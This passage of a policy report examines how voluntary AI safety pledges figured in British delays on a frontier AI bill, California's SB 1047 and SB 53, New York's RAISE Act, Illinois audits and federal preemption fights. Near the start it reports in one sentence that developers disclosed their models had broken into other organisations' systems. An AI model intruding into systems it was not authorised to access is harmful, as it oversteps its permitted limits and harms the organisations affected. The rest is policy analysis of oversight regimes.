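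Narayan was more explicit in August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Sandle reported for Reuters, in *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*, that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. Narayan said that if regulation came to seem the right mechanism, "of course, we will look at it". He also pointed out that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. He was clearly using a voluntary arrangement as a reason for ministers not to legislate yet.

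On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, referring to the "scale and seriousness of threats posed to human rights by artificial intelligence systems" (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). Lord Holmes had already written in February that a "wait and see, voluntary" approach was no longer acceptable (*Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, 2026). The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response to the committee (Privacy International, *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*).

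On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to another parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 8 October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

Four days later he opened a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), with the factory laws of the early nineteenth century, which he said had achieved little until Britain appointed inspectors in 1833. He used the example to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as new laws. But the factory inspectors had a statute to enforce, whereas the AI Security Institute relies on developers' consent. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a frontier AI bill.

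He did say that the government would look at amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans. She told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that a reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims of an incident, and not to AI companies.

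On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute. He also promised a cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One aim of the compact is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The announcement did not include a domestic law requiring developers to allow such checks.

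Labour MP Alex Sobel went much further in September, introducing a backbench bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The bill had no government support, and bills of this kind rarely become law without it.

### Do the pledges explain the difference?

The same pledges reached the EU and Britain at very different stages of lawmaking.

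| Pledge | Stage of EU law | Stage of British law |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Parliament and governments were negotiating the final text | Policy paper against new legislation, no bill |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Last weeks of negotiation | No government bill |
| Seoul commitments, 21 May 2024 | Governments gave final approval on the same day | No government bill, election called the next day |

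The EU's earlier start explains much of the contrast. After two years of negotiation, its institutions had a bill that nobody wanted to abandon, so opponents of the section on foundation models would have had to get it removed. In Britain, opponents of regulation only needed the government to keep doing nothing. The early start is not the whole explanation, though, because the Commission's original proposal contained so little about general-purpose models. Legislators settled the duties for those models in 2023, when voluntary codes were a realistic alternative.

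Britain's political system also gave supporters of voluntary codes more power to stop a law than the EU's did. In the EU, the three largest member states wanted a code instead of a law but had to compromise with the European Parliament. In Britain, the government largely controls Parliament's time, so ministers can delay a bill by not introducing it.

Growth policy explains Sunak's decisions well, since his government rejected a new law four months before the first White House pledge. It explains less well why the EU acted differently, because European governments also worried about competitiveness. That concern produced the three-country paper and probably contributed to the delays of 2026.

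American pressure is the best-supported explanation for Labour's delay, because reporting on the postponed bill directly named the Trump administration. The EU also faced American criticism, but it had already passed its law, and repealing a law is harder than not introducing one. At the February hearing, Lord Rook raised rumours that Britain was moving closer to the United States to secure a technology deal. Narayan replied that he was also working with India, South Korea and others, which did not rule out American influence on the bill.

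Still, Britain has been willing to regulate American technology companies in other areas. In his October speech Narayan listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent and a planned social media ban for under-16s. As in Congress, laws about harm to identifiable victims may be easier to pass than laws about risks the public cannot yet see. In February he had welcomed a shift in international discussions away from "abstract, very long-term questions" and towards harms people were already experiencing. A low sense of urgency may therefore also have held the bill back, at least until that summer's incidents.

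Those incidents offer a rough test of the claim that Britain waited because voluntary measures were working. If that had been the main reason, evidence of failure should have brought a bill closer. By late September Narayan himself was saying that the risks had grown and that countries had to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). The voluntary system had also failed in a more basic way when the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported this in October, when the institute resumed its work. Yet by the end of November the government had not announced a frontier bill. Four months is a short time in which to write a law, but ministers had not even said what kind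 of failure would require one. A British statute might not have solved the access problem either, since an American order could have forbidden a company to hand over a model that British law required it to provide.

The voluntary arrangements probably did not cause Labour to postpone its bill. The party promised a law after the Bletchley and Seoul agreements and planned to build on them. The arrangements did more to help ministers defend the delay, because the government could point to a respected institute that tested most of the leading models. Without the institute, the absence of a law would have been more embarrassing after the incidents of 2026, and a bill might have been somewhat more likely. However, if Kyle had introduced his bill in 2025, the same testing agreements would have supplied much of its content, as the Seoul frameworks did for the European code.

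## How were the pledges used in the fights over state laws?

While Congress held forums and Britain postponed its bill, American states began to pass bills on frontier AI. California's legislature passed one in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and a milder one in 2025, which he signed. New York and Illinois followed. These fights left better evidence of how the pledges were used than the debate in Congress did, because companies and trade groups had specific bills to write about, and some of the duties in those bills resembled promises that developers had already made.

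### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training a model and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place. Outside auditors would have checked their work. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

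Under California's AI bill, developers could have been liable for catastrophic harms (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Their employees would have gained the right to report dangerous models to the state attorney general or labor commissioner (Local News Matters, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024).

The bill's safety protocol was close to the framework that sixteen companies promised in Seoul that May. The rest of the bill went further than the Seoul and White House commitments, neither of which gave anyone a right to sue, created a regulator or required a developer to be able to shut a model down. A company that intended to keep its promises could therefore still have had reasons to oppose the bill.

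### Opponents who cited the pledges

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led much of the business opposition. In March 2024, CalChamber (2024) and its allies told a state Senate committee that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level". By August, it was citing the pledges as part of this argument. Its *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged legislators to vote against the bill, called for a national approach to avoid fragmented rules, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments.

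Taken literally, CalChamber's statement means that members signed because they preferred national measures to state ones. It is weak evidence of what the developers intended, because CalChamber was writing a year after the first signing, on behalf of many members that had signed nothing, and Wiener did not publish even an outline of his bill until September 2023, after that signing.

On 6 September 2024 a coalition of 14 organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. It wrote that the federal government was already acting and that many members had supported Biden's executive order and the White House commitments (CalChamber, 2024). The coalition said it would back "something similar in California by way of an Executive Order or bill next year". It was asking for delay, and the pledge was one of several reasons it gave for thinking it safe to wait. But the commitments take up only part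 of one sentence in the letter, which mostly deals with developers' liability for what other people do with their models, the shutdown requirement, a duty on cloud companies to identify customers, and vague definitions.

OpenAI's letter of 21 August carries more weight because the company had signed both pledges. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the bill's focus on safe development, but that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. It listed the July 2023 commitments among the federal steps already taken, and later said that they had "reinforced our existing practices" and helped to standardise safety work across the industry.

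In that second passage, OpenAI describes the commitments as part of Biden's executive order, which it said it had "signed on to". No company signed the order, which Biden issued three months after the first pledges. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, this wording made a voluntary promise look like part of a federal regulatory system.

OpenAI said it wanted federal rules; it did not argue that the pledges made regulation unnecessary. It supported three bills in Congress, but none would have put safety duties on developers. One was the Senate's bill on the AI Safety Institute and voluntary standards, and the other two dealt with computing resources for researchers and with AI education. If California had followed OpenAI's advice, the company would have had to meet only its own pledges and the executive order's short-lived reporting requirement.

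The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, also mentioned voluntary measures, saying it supported those proposed by the White House and by NIST, the federal standards agency (CCIA, 2024). It gave a different reason for opposing SB 1047, arguing that the bill made developers responsible for unforeseen uses of their technology.

Several other opponents made different arguments. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Two more technology trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), warned of damage to innovation, the state's economy and national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

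Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on developers who share their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The passages Local News Matters quoted from Google's letter were about innovation and which level of government should act.

### The House Democrats' objections

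On 15 August eight Democrats from California's delegation in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. According to Roll Call, they wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill neglected existing problems such as deepfakes. They also worried that it would harm open-source software and the state's economy.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had made similar points in a letter to Wiener a week earlier. She objected that the bill relied on testing guidance that "does not yet exist" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then told the speaker of the California Assembly that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that the state should defer to Congress on it. Lofgren did not mention the companies' pledges in either letter.

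Lofgren's argument is hard to combine with an appeal to the pledges. If nobody knew how to test models for dangerous capabilities, the companies' promise in Seoul to do so was worth little. If the companies did know how, a legal requirement to test was less premature than she claimed. An opponent of the bill could answer that a company may reasonably promise to do its best with immature methods but refuse to be liable when they fail. That position is coherent, but it implies that the pledge gives the public less than the law would.

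### Supporters cited the same promises

Supporters of SB 1047 used the pledges more than its opponents did. In his reply to OpenAI, Wiener said that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test large models for catastrophic risks. Payment Expert (2024) reported that he also said OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That claim was a little unfair, since OpenAI had objected to letting state agencies enforce safety protocols, though it had not said that any of the duties was impossible to meet.

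The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. In a statement from his office that day, Senator Scott Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He repeated the claim in another statement from his office when the state Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 9. The claim was true of the testing requirement but not of the shutdown duty, the audits or the liability.

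Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, used the pledges to answer the members of Congress. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi wrote that the letter to Newsom implied the bill's testing requirements were not yet possible, although many of the top developers had agreed to the same things at the White House. Gandhi also cited polling in which 77% of likely California voters supported SB 1047. Pollsters can easily tilt a question about an unfamiliar bill, but the result doesn't suggest that a year of company promises had persuaded Californians they didn't need a law.

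Anthropic used the voluntary frameworks both to support the idea of a law and to argue for a weaker one. In July 2024 it told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's protocols were similar in spirit to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted, and that sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish. It said it had applied its own framework to two major product launches and found it "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a $100 million model. In Denicolò's model, this kind of evidence persuades the government.

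Anthropic also used the same experience to argue against detailed rules. Its framework was less than a year old, and the first launch had uncovered many ambiguities in it. The company therefore asked California not to prescribe what a safety protocol should contain. Under its proposal, the state could act against a developer that failed to publish or follow its protocol, or lied about it, and could step in when a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Anthropic also asked legislators to scrap the planned regulator and extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days.

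Wiener accepted many of the changes. He dropped the separate agency and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, said California should probably pass the bill.

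The amendments weakened SB 1047, and Anthropic based its main argument for one of them on its voluntary framework. The bill would probably have been weakened even without the pledges, because startup founders and investors had attacked the perjury clause in particular, and Wiener wanted some industry support before the final votes.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 without mentioning the companies' pledges. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even when people used them for basic tasks, and he wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

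Newsom cited the federal AI Safety Institute for its guidance on national security risks, but did not suggest that companies' cooperation with it was enough. He also rejected OpenAI's argument, which had drawn on the pledges, that California should leave frontier models to the federal government. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted".

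Newsom's veto message was a public justification and may have left out some of his reasons. He was under pressure from large companies, investors and senior members of his own party, and existing voluntary safeguards may have made a veto easier to defend. But the bill's opponents had many other arguments, and there is little reason to think he would have signed it without the pledges.

Lofgren praised the veto and said the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener called the developers' commitments admirable but said such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

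| Author | Position on SB 1047 | Use of the pledges |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber, floor alert | Against | Cited as members' support for a national approach |
| OpenAI | Against | Cited twice as federal progress |
| CCIA | Against | Endorsed voluntary measures, but opposed the bill over liability |
| CalChamber, veto request | Against | Cited as evidence that members support AI safety |
| House Science Committee Democrats (Lofgren's letter); Lofgren and Eshoo | Against | None |
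| Anthropic, July letter | For, if amended | Cited the Seoul commitments and company frameworks to show that a duty was workable |
| Office of Senator Scott Wiener; Gandhi | For | Cited as proof that companies had already accepted the bill's testing duties |
| Newsom | Vetoed it | None |

### SB 53 made the frameworks compulsory

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. In a letter supporting Wiener's next bill, Encode (2025), formerly Encode Justice, wrote that the group's 2025 report followed the principle of "trust but verify". The report called for adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection and more openness about developers' safety practices.

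Wiener put these ideas into SB 53. He said the new bill moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Wiener's office said in a press release that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on testing and safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

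The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. Most of these subjects also appear in the Seoul commitments. The company must then follow its framework. If it doesn't, or if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

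As Encode pointed out, California's SB 53 prescribes no technical standards, so each developer still sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk, as it did under the Seoul commitments. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because the state can penalise them for breaking precise promises but has little to enforce if they promised almost nothing.

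Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stronger federal rules, but its description of the law is fair. An earlier version of Wiener's bill included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

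Much of SB 53 resembles the law that Anthropic had proposed in July 2024.

| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | The developer writes it but must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer decides | The developer decides, but must cover listed subjects |
| Enforcement before any harm | Limited, mainly to imminent threats | Failure to publish or follow the plan, false statements, imminent catastrophe | Failure to publish or follow the plan, false statements |
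| Liability after a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, if a poor plan contributed | No new liability |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None | None; an existing emergency office receives reports |

SB 53 doesn't make developers liable when a defective safety plan contributes to a catastrophe, although Anthropic had called such liability the core of its proposal. The law is milder in this respect than what Anthropic, a leading developer, had offered to support a year earlier. The similarities between the law and the proposal don't prove that legislators copied Anthropic, since Newsom's expert group also favoured disclosure and his veto had made another bill based on liability unattractive.

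### OpenAI's request and Anthropic's endorsement

On 12 August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's frontier AI requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid conflicting state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements of this kind with CAISI (the renamed AI Safety Institute).

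The two routes OpenAI proposed differ a great deal. The European code is backed by the AI Act, and a company following it would already be doing much of what SB 53 required. However, the code lets a developer give its full framework to the regulator without publishing it, and publication was the main purpose of the California bill. CAISI had no power to penalise a developer, and its agreements were about access to models for testing. If California had accepted the CAISI route, a company could have met a statutory duty by making a voluntary agreement. That proposal was the clearest attempt in the state contests to replace binding rules with a voluntary arrangement.

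California did not accept either route, so signing the European code or a federal testing agreement does not exempt a developer from the law. The final text does let a state office recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance with standards for reporting safety incidents at least as strict as California's. A developer can then follow the recognised federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules, but it must still publish and follow a framework. OpenAI's letter may have contributed to this narrow concession, though other supporters of SB 53 also wanted it to fit with any future federal rules. When Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed the path it created towards alignment with the federal government.

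Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also said the bill would formalise practices it and other leading developers already followed, and that without such a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, since it already published a detailed framework and less careful rivals would have more to change.

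Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 was probably more than a tactic to head off a stricter bill. It had refused to support the original version of SB 1047, but it gave qualified approval to an amended version that was still much stricter than SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and then asked for a way around SB 53, which fits better with a preference for keeping its promises voluntary. But it may simply have objected to state regulation, since it accepted the European code that same summer.

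### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, as in California. It would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

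Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended law dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. Most of it takes effect in January 2027.

Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, criticised the original bill as too broad. After Hochul signed the narrower version, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported it and called for a federal law. A political committee funded partly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the bill's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, its first target. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

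Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require third-party safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). The annual, independent audits address the weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in California's law, because an auditor can examine records that the public never sees. The signatories of the White House and Seoul pledges had not promised a yearly audit of their compliance.

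### Did the pledges weaken these laws or help to pass them?

No state legislature dropped a frontier AI bill because companies had made pledges. CalChamber asked Newsom to wait until the following year, and California did wait a year, but his stated reasons were unrelated to the pledges. The attempt to replace SB 53's duties with voluntary agreements failed.

The pledges had their largest effect on the text of SB 53, and they probably did more to lay the groundwork for that law than to weaken it. This judgment depends on what California would have passed without them. In 2024 the legislature approved, by wide margins, a tougher bill that included an oversight board and liability for catastrophes, so legislators were willing to act without the pledges. The governor vetoed that bill but later signed SB 53, which requires companies to publish and follow their own frameworks. Without existing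 frameworks to build on, Wiener might have had to settle for a weaker bill or risk a second veto.

The evidence that the voluntary frameworks diluted legislation is stronger in New York. The legislature there had also passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, and Hochul could point to SB 53 as a milder alternative already adopted in California, where most frontier developers are based. The frameworks had shaped SB 53, so they indirectly helped to weaken the RAISE Act. But industry lobbying and the Trump administration's hostility to state AI laws would have given Hochul reasons to seek a softer bill anyway.

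The Illinois law makes it harder to argue that writing the pledges into law prevented stronger rules. Once California had required companies to have frameworks, Illinois legislators could focus on checking whether companies followed them.

The legislators who wrote the three laws still saw a use for voluntary agreements. On 4 September 2026, Wiener, Bores and Representative Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the leading developers to negotiate a pact to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, they wanted independent outsiders to verify the pact and stressed that it would not replace state, federal or international action. They asked for a voluntary pact because it could take effect while governments were still working on laws.

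## Were voluntary federal arrangements offered in exchange for overriding state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called federal preemption. Developers who dislike state rules on frontier AI can therefore ask Congress for a single law that displaces them all, instead of fighting them state by state. In March 2025, six months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI suggested what the industry could offer the federal government in return.

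### OpenAI's proposal of March 2025

When the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy, Lehane (2025) replied for OpenAI. He proposed that the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, work with developers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The government would learn about the newest models' risks and abilities, partly by testing them on secure federal premises. Companies would receive classified threat intelligence and an easier path to federal contracts. In exchange for giving the government access to their models, they would also get relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

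Under OpenAI's proposal, companies that took part would receive liability protections, "including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane cited the vetoed SB 1047 as an example, so OpenAI was in effect asking for protection against later, similar state bills. Insurance Journal (2025) also described the proposal as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models.

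OpenAI's proposal to replace binding state law with a voluntary arrangement is clearer evidence of intent than anything in the state contests of 2024, because it came from a leading developer. But it is evidence from only one company, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI signed the White House commitments in 2023. Lehane's stated reason for the proposal was competition with China. He argued that state laws would be easier to enforce against American developers than Chinese ones and could cause the United States to lose its lead. He proposed no federal safety duties to replace the state ones.

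The plan would have rewarded companies for joining by exempting only participants from state law. The government could have punished a company that stopped cooperating by withdrawing the exemption. Lehane did not suggest this or explain what a company would have to do if a test went badly.

Google also asked for preemption, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. But Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only an act of Congress could override state law, so the administration could not grant the request by itself.

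### Preemption with nothing in return

Republicans in Congress first tried to override state AI laws without asking developers for anything. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version would have withheld federal money from states that enforced them (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin exaggerates opposition to the idea. Still, opposition among Republicans had doomed the moratorium, and one of them, Marsha Blackburn, wrote the amendment that removed it.

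Supporters tried again by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, and that failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It could not cancel a state law, and National Law Review pointed out shortly before the signing that OpenAI's own footnote undermined the idea that an executive order could do so.

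The administration could still pressure states. In February 2026 it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. There was no equivalent federal requirement.

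Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and favoured "industry-led standards". States could keep laws of general application, such as those protecting children and consumers. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) also described a bill from Blackburn that combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property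 and conservative speech. Blackburn offered these protections in return for overriding state laws, and developers' voluntary safety work was not the main part of the offer.

### Voluntary review without preemption

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with CAISI, the federal testing centre, even though Congress had refused them preemption. OpenAI's June 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, listed pre-release evaluations by CAISI among the arrangements that frontier developers had already adopted. The companies evidently had other reasons to take part, such as access to government expertise on weapons and cyber attacks, or good relations with an administration that could make trouble for them.

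In May 2026 the White House prepared an order on voluntary review of new models, prompted by fears that systems such as Anthropic's unreleased Mythos could threaten cybersecurity. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and was concerned that it could shrink America's lead over China, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

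SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), citing Politico, reported that those in the technology industry who had objected to the order included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, while OpenAI supported it. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose voluntary testing. Fortune, also citing Politico, said he later told Trump he feared the testing would become a licensing regime in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

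Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) gave a compatible account, in which Sacks secured a voluntary framework and a shorter review period while others pushed to make the review mandatory. Axios relied on one unnamed source and Fortune on another outlet's reporting, so the evidence is second-hand. If it is accurate, a leading opponent of regulation thought that voluntary testing might lead to a law, whereas critics of voluntary commitments usually fear that they will forestall one.

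Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

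The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or government approval before release. This wording addresses the concern that Politico attributed to Sacks, but it cannot stop Congress from passing a mandatory scheme or a later president from replacing the order. The order did not override any state law, so the government was asking companies for the cooperation OpenAI had offered in 2025 without granting the relief from state laws that OpenAI had requested.

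Officials finished the detailed framework in August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to it at a White House meeting, but Nolan reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Her sources said it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, although officials had not clearly defined either condition. It apparently left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

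Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" devised in private. Secrecy also made the framework a poor substitute for laws like California's, because outsiders could not judge the review without seeing its terms.

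### What companies hoped to gain in Congress

Semafor reported a day after the signing that AI companies hoped the June order would strengthen their case for federal legislation. Sam Altman was already visiting congressional leaders to promote OpenAI's new blueprint. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption", and that the order "didn't achieve what a lot of companies were hoping for".

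So at least some companies expected to use a voluntary arrangement to help win a law overriding state rules. The report doesn't identify them or show that they accepted voluntary review for this reason. There is also little sign that the strategy worked. Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said that Trump's order was not enough and that states would have to act until Congress did. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that before the order "we were willing to talk", which suggests that the order may even have made a deal harder.

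OpenAI was by then offering more than voluntary cooperation. In its June blueprint, it wrote that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments" and called for these federal duties:

- Companies would publish frontier safety frameworks, protect their model weights and report critical safety incidents.
- Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year.
- Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

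CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. With this system in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism" because states had developed the rules first and Congress would then adopt them nationally. It named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the foundation.

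OpenAI's position had changed considerably in 15 months. In March 2025 no state had a frontier safety law. By June 2026 California's was in force, New York had enacted one and Illinois legislators had passed theirs. A purely voluntary offer was no longer worth much to Congress, especially as the companies were already cooperating with CAISI. This fits the economic model of forestalling, which predicts that an industry will offer more as the threat of law rises. But the change could have other causes. AI models had become much better at hacking, which could have changed OpenAI's view of what safety required, and any federal law would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

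Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that the blueprint's weakness was its timing. Congress can override state laws in a day, but it would take years for CAISI to develop tests for dangers such as loss of control and for a market of qualified assessors to form. If preemption came first, working state laws would lose force before the federal system could function. OpenAI had written that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which might avoid this gap if Congress took the phrase to mean a working system rather than just an enacted law.

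Khan also noted that the evaluation would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with new releases. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety that would let the government block or reverse a release.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main safety duties closely followed California's. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Tech Times reported that licensed private organisations would also audit these developers twice a year.

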